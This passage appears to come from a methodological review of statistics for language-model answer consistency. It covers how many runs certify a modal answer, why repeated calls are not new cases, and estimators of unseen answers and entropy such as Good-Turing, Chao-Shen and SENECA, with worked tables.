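Ota and colleagues tested two open models on 30 problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, ten olympiad-level science problems and 72 emergency-room cases in which the model had to assign a level of urgency and decide where the patient should go next. They collected 1,000 answers per problem and used the most common one as the target. They simulated 500 attempts at each of five budgets, from 64 to 1,024 runs, by drawing answers at random from the 1,000.

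The table shows the share of attempts that ended in certification, averaged over problems, and the mean number of runs the successful attempts took.

| Model and task | Certified within 64 runs | Within 256 runs | Within 1,024 runs | Mean runs to certify, budget of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, emergency room | 98% | 100% | 100% | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 72% | 83% | 94% | 114 |
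| Qwen3-30B, science | 29% | 36% | 56% | 436 |
| gpt-oss-20b, emergency room | 64% | 82% | 92% | 128 |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 60% | 77% | 83% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 19% | 27% | 48% | 495 |

The number of runs needed to identify a question's most common answer ranges from a dozen or fewer to more than a thousand. On the science problems, gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem in 1,024 runs. The last column understates total usage because it leaves out the failed attempts, which used the whole budget.

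The number of runs needed for certification depends mainly on the gap between the two most common answers. When the gap is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. In a simulation with a gap of one percentage point, 2,048 runs led to certification in only 0.6% of attempts.

To check for false certifications, the team repeated the experiment with the second most common answer as the target. The highest false certification rate for any combination of problem, budget and method was 5.2%, about what a 5% limit allows given random variation in the simulations.

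The ability to stop early makes CITE less effective when the budget is fixed. A rival method that requires a fixed number of runs certified at least as many answers as CITE at every budget, with an advantage of up to nine percentage points. CITE is more useful when each run is expensive and many questions are likely to be easy.

The guarantee applies only if the researcher names the target in advance. Certifying whichever answer is ahead would need a further correction, and Ota and colleagues leave open how many extra runs that would take. A simple alternative is to choose the target from a few preliminary runs, set those runs aside and start the test with new ones.

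The most common answer can also be wrong. In several of the emergency-room cases that the test certified after nine runs, the model always gave the same answer, but it did not match the reference answer.

### Why three runs can be enough for an average

Many studies repeat each question only a few times, and this can be a sound choice. Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *HoarePrompt*, had language models judge whether each of 645 programs met its written requirements. They calculated that three runs of every experiment would be enough, using this formula:

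R = Z² × P(1 − P) / (X × ε²)

R is the number of runs per program, and X is the number of programs, 645. P is the expected consistency of the verdicts, which the team set to 0.963, the average confidence it had observed. Z is 2.33, the value for a 98% confidence level, and ε is the acceptable margin of error, 0.01. These values give R = 5.43 × 0.0356 / (645 × 0.0001), or about 3.0.

The formula treats all 1,935 runs as one sample, which is reasonable and even cautious for an average over these 645 programs. The variance of a single run's outcome on a program is p(1 − p), where p is that program's consistency. The average of these variances can't exceed P(1 − P), where P is the average of p across the programs.

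The same three runs say little about any one program. If a model's verdict on a program is a coin toss between "correct" and "incorrect", three runs will agree a quarter of the time. Two very different models could have the same average consistency of 0.963:

| How the consistency is spread | Programs on which three runs would all agree | Programs with a coin-toss verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every program has a modal share of 0.963 | About 576 of 645 | 0 |
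| Most verdicts never change, and the rest are coin tosses | About 609 of 645 | About 48 |

In the second case, about 12 of the 48 coin-toss programs would still produce three identical verdicts, which would look the same as stable ones. The total number of unanimous programs could still distinguish the two models, because the gap of 33 is several times larger than random variation would explain. Three runs per program can therefore show how common unstable verdicts are, but can't reliably identify them.

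The margin of one percentage point applies only to average consistency. The study's main results are correlations between the verdicts and the programs' actual correctness. These correlations are also uncertain because the team tested a limited number of programs, and extra runs can't reduce that uncertainty.

The bound for identical runs shows how much pooling questions can help. Suppose five runs agree on each of 100 questions. The chance of agreement on a question with modal share m is at most m⁴, so the chance of agreement on all 100 is at most the product of their m⁴ terms. For a given average modal share M, this product is largest when all the shares are equal, so it is at most M⁴⁰⁰. Setting M⁴⁰⁰ to 0.05 gives M = 0.9925.

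The researcher can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the average modal share on the 100 questions is at least 0.99, although the lower bound for any one of them is still only 0.48. If the model split evenly between two answers on one question and never changed its answer on the other 99, the average would still be 0.995.

A conclusion about new questions depends on the number of questions tested, not the number of runs. If the 100 questions are a random sample, the 95% lower bound on the share of similar questions on which five runs would agree is 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.97. Running each question 50 times instead of five would test these questions more strictly, but the sample would still contain only 100 of them.

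As with agent tasks, it is usually better to spread a fixed number of runs over many questions when estimating an average. If pairwise agreement averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between questions, two runs on each of 1,000 questions would estimate the average with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Using the same 2,000 runs for twenty on each of 100 questions would give a standard error of at least 2 points. Comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks, however, can require dozens of runs of each agent.

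An interval for new questions must also account for the grouping of runs by question. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a related case, in which several questions belonged to the same task. In small samples, intervals based on normal approximations had poor coverage, even after a standard adjustment for grouping. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

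### Repeated calls and new cases

*Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with counting repeated runs as new cases. The team converted scientists' notebooks into instructions for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent then chose one of five actions for each file of instrument data, such as keeping the whole recording, flagging it for review or leaving it out. The 48 files came from three laboratory sessions. For each file and each version of the system, the team made five separate calls and took the majority answer.

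In one session with 22 files, three versions of the system were perfectly consistent, since each chose the same action in all five calls on any given file. But they differed greatly in how often they agreed with the experts' decisions.

| Version | Files with five identical calls | Files with the right action | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notebook text | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 0.09 |
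| Simplified instructions and a rule-based check | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 0.00 |
| Full system | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 1.00 |

Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first version consistently chose the wrong action for 20 files. The second flagged every file for review. This was right for 20 of them, but its kappa was 0 because it never distinguished one file from another. Only a comparison with the experts' decisions could reveal either problem, so more calls would not have helped.

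Liu and colleagues calculated a Wilson interval of 85.1% to 100% for the full system's accuracy, based on the 22 files. Treating the 110 calls as separate cases would have raised the lower end to 96.6%. That would have been far too optimistic, because the four extra calls on each file gave no information about how the system would handle a different file.

The repeated calls do support a claim about consistency. The reasoning used for the 100 questions gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.97 on the average modal share for these 22 files, with five identical calls each. That bound applies to all three versions, including the one that was nearly always wrong.

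The 22 files all come from one session, so even they are not independent tests of how the system would perform in another experiment. The version that used the original notebook text chose the right action for none of the 17 files in the first session, two of the 22 in the second and eight of the nine in the third. Testing it only on the third session would have given an accuracy of 89%, and repeating the calls on those nine files, however many times, would not have shown how badly it did on the other two sessions.

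## Estimating answers that have not yet appeared

Ten runs of an open question can easily miss answers that the model would give in later runs. Suppose researchers ask a model ten times to name a common cause of headaches. Six replies name dehydration, two name stress, one names lack of sleep and one names eye strain, so the answer classes have sizes 6, 2, 1 and 1. In other runs, the model might occasionally name caffeine or noise.

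An answer with probability p is absent from all ten runs with probability (1 − p)^10. This is 60% for an answer the model gives one time in 20, and 90% for an answer it gives one time in 100. If a model had ten equally likely answers, ten runs would reveal only six or seven of them on average. The number of observed classes therefore tends to understate how varied the model's answers are.

The plug-in entropy is also too low on average. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two runs match half the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69. The average is 0.35. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, explain that this happens in general because entropy is a concave function of the answer shares. The observed shares are correct on average, but their random variation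 lowers the average entropy.

If the number of possible answers r is fixed and the number of runs n is large, the plug-in entropy falls short by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats, according to *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026). The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back. In the headache example, the plug-in entropy is 1.09 nats, and the correction raises it to 1.24 if the four observed answers are the only possible ones. But r should include the answers that have not appeared, and the researcher doesn't know how many there are. The formula is also unreliable when there are more possible answers than runs. Fifty equally likely answers have an entropy of 3.91 nats, but the plug-in entropy of ten runs cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30.

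Pairwise agreement can be estimated correctly on average, however many answers are missing. For the headache example, the unbiased formula gives (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/90, or 0.36. The plug-in version, which is too high on average, gives 0.42. Rare answers also affect agreement much less than they affect entropy. An answer with a probability of 1% adds 0.0001 to the chance that two runs match, but it adds 0.046 nats to the entropy. Researchers therefore need to account for unseen answers if they want to know how varied the answers are, but not if they only want to know how often two runs agree.

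### What single appearances reveal

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) uses the naturalist Corbet's well-known butterfly counts from the Malay Peninsula, published in 1941. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. With so many species caught only once, further collecting would probably have turned up new ones. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely caught species to study the unseen part of an animal population, and how Good later made the number of things seen once central to estimating the chance of seeing something new.

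We can apply this idea to a language model by treating each of the ten runs as if it came last. Its answer would then be new only if none of the other nine runs gave the same answer. In the headache example, this is true of two runs, the ones that named lack of sleep and eye strain, so the estimated chance that a run gives a new answer is 2/10.

This is the Good-Turing estimate. Let f₁ be the number of classes that appeared exactly once, known as singletons:

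Missing mass ≈ f₁/n

Coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

The missing mass is the total probability of the answers that have not appeared, and the coverage is the total probability of those that have. The estimated coverage here is 0.8.

Strictly, the calculation estimates the chance of a new answer after nine runs instead of ten, so it is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. Random error is a bigger problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of answers. With 95% probability, the error is no larger than:

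1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

For ten runs, this limit is 1.70, which is uninformative because the missing mass cannot exceed 1. It takes about 2,600 runs to guarantee an error below 0.1. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the limit but can still be substantial. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a large-sample result that the root-mean-square error is at least about 0.78/√n in the least favourable case. For ten runs, that is about 0.25, which is larger than the estimated missing mass of 0.2 in the example.

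McCabe and colleagues estimate the total number of possible answers by dividing the number of observed classes by the coverage, which gives 4/0.8, or 5, in the example. This treats coverage as the share of classes that have appeared, but the Good-Turing formula estimates the total probability of those classes. The two are equal only if unseen answers are as likely, on average, as observed ones. Unseen answers are usually rarer, so 5 is likely to be too low. If the missing 20% of probability were split among 20 answers with a probability of 1% each, there would be 24 possible answers.

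### Correcting the entropy

The Chao-Shen estimator, which Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published in 2003 for measuring species diversity, uses the estimated coverage to correct the entropy. It has two steps:

1. **Reduce the observed shares.** Multiply each one by the coverage, so that some probability is left for unseen answers. The observed shares of rare answers need reducing because a rare answer that happens to appear looks more common than it is. By a formula in Lee and Böhme (2024), *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, an answer with a true probability of 1% has an average share of about 10% in the sets of ten runs that include it.
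2. **Give rare answers more weight.** Divide each class's contribution to the entropy, −p ln p, by the probability that a class of that size appears at least once, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If such a class appears in only half of all samples, each one observed has to represent two.

The table applies these steps to the headache example.

| Answer | Observed share | Reduced share | Contribution to entropy | Chance of appearing in ten runs | Corrected contribution |
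|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydration | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| Stress | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| Lack of sleep | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| Eye strain | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| **Total** | | | | | **1.42** |

The corrected entropy is 1.42 nats, compared with 1.09 for the plug-in estimate. Half of the corrected total comes from two answers that appeared once each, so the result depends heavily on those two runs.

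### When the correction fails

The correction changes nothing when all ten runs agree, which is the case where researchers are most likely to overestimate consistency. There are no singletons, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the entropy stays at zero. Yet the bounds for unanimous runs show that ten identical runs are compatible with a model that gives other answers about a quarter of the time.

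If all ten runs differ, every class is a singleton and the estimated coverage is zero. The Chao-Shen formula then divides zero by zero, and the estimated number of classes is infinite. Arora and colleagues avoid this by counting one singleton fewer than they observed. For ten runs, this gives a coverage of 0.1 and an entropy of 4.82 nats, equivalent to about 124 equally likely answers. The figure of 124 comes from this adjustment, since the runs show only that the model has many answers.

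The correction can also make an estimate worse when a rare answer appears. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.06 nats. In about 9% of sets of ten runs, the rare answer appears exactly once. The plug-in entropy is then 0.33 nats, already much too high, and the Chao-Shen estimate is higher still, at 0.53 nats.

McCabe and colleagues designed a hybrid estimator to address some of these failures by adding a second estimate of the number of classes, computed from the probability that each answer entails each of the others. This estimate equals the number of classes if every pair of answers matches either completely or not at all, and takes values in between when some matches are partial. The hybrid estimator uses the larger of the two estimates, or the second one if all the answers differ. It then divides the number of observed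 classes by the chosen estimate and uses this ratio as the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula.

The hybrid estimator therefore gives a usable result when all ten runs differ. It can also give a positive entropy when all ten runs are in one class, if the entailment model assigns a probability below 1 to their matching. But that entropy comes from uncertainty about whether the observed answers are equivalent, and is not direct evidence about answers that have not appeared.

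### Testing the estimators against 100 runs

McCabe and colleagues tested the three estimators on four sets of questions, using five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They estimated the semantic entropy for each question from ten answers generated at temperature 1 and compared it with a reference value calculated from 100 answers. The table shows the mean squared errors for Gemma-2, which has 9 billion parameters.

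| Questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| POTATO (several correct answers per question) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The hybrid estimator had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Its advantage was greatest where the plug-in entropy was least accurate. On BioASQ, taking square roots gives a typical error of 1.28 for the plug-in entropy and 0.88 for the hybrid. The hybrid's error is still large, so its entropy estimate for a single question is rough.

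The true entropy is unknown, so the test depends on how well 100 runs estimate it. McCabe and colleagues defend this choice by measuring how much each additional ten runs changed the distribution of answers. The changes became small well before 100 runs. This suggests the shares of the common answers had settled, but many rare answers could still be missing. If the unseen answers have a total probability of 10%, ten more runs would reveal only about one of them.

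The reference is also a plug-in estimate, computed from the models' probabilities instead of counts, so it is probably too low as well. One POTATO question has 722 correct answers, and 100 runs can show at most 100 of them. The test therefore probably understates how far the plug-in entropy of ten runs falls below the true value. It also counts any estimate above the reference as an error, even if it is closer to the true value. The low reference is unlikely to change the finding that the hybrid estimator beats the plug-in version, because the hybrid estimates were usually below the reference too.

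The main exception was the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 on POTATO, where the hybrid estimates were too high on average. McCabe and colleagues traced this to three questions. For each one, the model gave only two different answers in 100 runs, and both appeared within the first ten. The hybrid estimate for these questions was about ten times the reference, even when it used all 100 runs.

A more accurate entropy estimate does not always detect incorrect answers better. The hybrid entropy estimate detected them better than the other entropy estimates did, but the hybrid estimate of the number of classes did at least as well by itself.

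### Solving for the missing probability

The Good-Turing estimate uses only the number of singletons. SENECA, the method McCabe and Huang developed, uses all the class sizes and an estimate of how many answers are missing. It looks for a missing mass that is consistent with itself:

1. Choose a trial value m for the missing mass.
2. Multiply the observed shares by 1 − m, and divide m equally among the unseen answers.
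3. Calculate the missing mass that ten runs would leave on average if these were the true probabilities.
4. Adjust m until the result of step 3 equals m.

The method then puts this missing mass into the Chao-Shen formula. For the headache example, the method gives a missing mass of 0.13 if one answer is unseen and 0.25 if five are. The entropy hardly changes, rising from 1.41 to 1.43 nats. The assumed number of unseen answers matters more when all ten runs give different answers. The entropy is then 3.8 nats if ten answers are unseen and 4.2 nats if 30 are.

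McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on simulated data, where they knew the true entropy. They used 72 distributions with 2 to 50 possible labels and drew ten items from each distribution 1,000 times. The table gives root-mean-square errors for two of the eight types of distribution. In the skewed type, a Zipf distribution, the most common label has a probability of about one half when there are ten or more labels.

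| Distribution | Possible labels | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equally likely | 2 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| All labels equally likely | 20 to 50 | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Skewed | 2 to 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Skewed | 20 to 50 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

SENECA's advantage over Chao-Shen was large only when many labels had similar probabilities. A fairly consistent model's answers are more like the skewed distribution, where the two methods had almost the same error. SENECA also gives the same result as the plug-in entropy when all the runs agree.

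In a test on five language models and six sets of questions, SENECA detected incorrect answers slightly better than the plug-in entropy. But four other corrected estimators, including Chao-Shen, had average AUROCs within about 0.0006 of SENECA's, so the choice of correction made almost no difference.

### Fitting a distribution to the class sizes

Ma and Yang estimate the unseen part from an unlabelled histogram, which keeps the class sizes but not the answers they belong to. In the headache example, the histogram is 6, 2, 1 and 1, plus a zero for each unseen answer. Their method treats each class size as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, whose average is the number of runs multiplied by the answer's probability. The method then finds the collection of probabilities that makes the observed sizes most likely, and calculates the entropy from it.

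The method needs the total number of possible answers. Ma and Yang also developed a version that estimates this number, but in their test on language models they set it to 25 for every question. If all ten runs give different answers, this setting determines the result. The best fit is then 25 equally likely answers, so the entropy is ln 25, or 3.22 nats, whatever the question. If all ten runs agree, the best fit gives practically all the probability to one answer, so the entropy stays close to zero.

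The test covered four models and three sets of questions, and its goal was to identify questions on which a model was unstable. Each combination had 200 questions, with ten answers to each. Ma and Yang defined stability by how closely 50 other answers resembled a reference answer that the same model gave at low temperature, so a model that repeated the same mistake counted as stable. This makes the test more relevant to consistency than one based on correct answers. The new method had a higher AUROC than the plug-in entropy in nine of the 12 combinations and a lower AUROC in the other three. The largest gain was from 0.766 to 0.781.

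The method may be more useful for predicting how many new answers further runs would reveal. Ma and Yang tested a similar prediction on Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. They used the words in 60 randomly chosen sonnets to predict how many new words would appear in a further sample of the remaining sonnets. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the other methods they compared, particularly when the further sample was at least as large as the first.

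### Starting from a belief about the possible answers

A Bayesian estimator can give a clearly positive entropy even after ten identical runs, because it combines the runs with a prior assumption about how the probabilities might be spread. Arora and colleagues describe one such method, the Wolpert-Wolf estimator. If the prior treats every possible set of probabilities as equally plausible, the estimate after ten identical runs is 0.25 nats assuming two possible answers and 1.49 nats assuming ten. The difference comes entirely from the assumed number of possible answers.

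*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) handles this by assigning a probability to each possible number of meanings and updating these probabilities as answers arrive. It calculates both the average and the variance of the semantic entropy, so researchers can see how uncertain the estimate is. The starting assumption still matters when there are few runs, but it is explicit, so others can examine and change it.

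### False singletons

All of these methods take the answer classes as correct, but the equivalence rule sometimes puts a reworded answer in a class of its own. This false singleton looks like a rare answer and therefore like evidence that other rare answers are missing. Suppose one of the six dehydration replies says "not drinking enough water", and the judge fails to match it with the other five:

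| Estimate | Correct classes (6, 2, 1, 1) | One reply wrongly split off (5, 2, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Number of possible answers | 5 | 7.1 |
| Plug-in entropy | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Chao-Shen entropy | 1.42 | 1.81 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The error raises the Chao-Shen entropy by 0.39 nats but the plug-in entropy by only 0.27, because the Chao-Shen correction counts the false singleton as evidence of unseen answers. Even if all ten replies mean the same thing, wrongly splitting off one of them produces an estimated missing mass of 0.1.

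A false match has the opposite effect. If the judge puts "lack of sleep" and "eye strain" in the same class, the sizes become 6, 2 and 2. No singletons remain, so the estimated missing mass falls from 0.2 to zero.

McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that false splits could make the final entropy too high. Their comparison with 100 runs can't show how often this happened, because they used the same clustering method for the estimates and the reference. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats the estimated chance of a new item as an upper bound when its clustering relies on wording and so may leave paraphrases separate.

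Ecologists have a similar problem when they identify species from DNA, because a sequencing error can look like a new species seen only once. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* describes a correction by Chiu and Chao, who estimate the true number of singletons from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. Those numbers are more reliable because the same error is unlikely to occur repeatedly. The correction is hard to apply to ten runs of a language model because they seldom produce enough classes of those sizes. The headache example has one class of two and none of three or four.

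With so few runs, checking the singletons by hand is more practical. The headache example has only two, and a person can quickly compare each with the other answers. This catches any reply that the judge wrongly put in a class of its own, the error that most inflates the estimate of unseen answers. It doesn't catch different answers that the judge wrongly merged, so someone also needs to read the larger classes.
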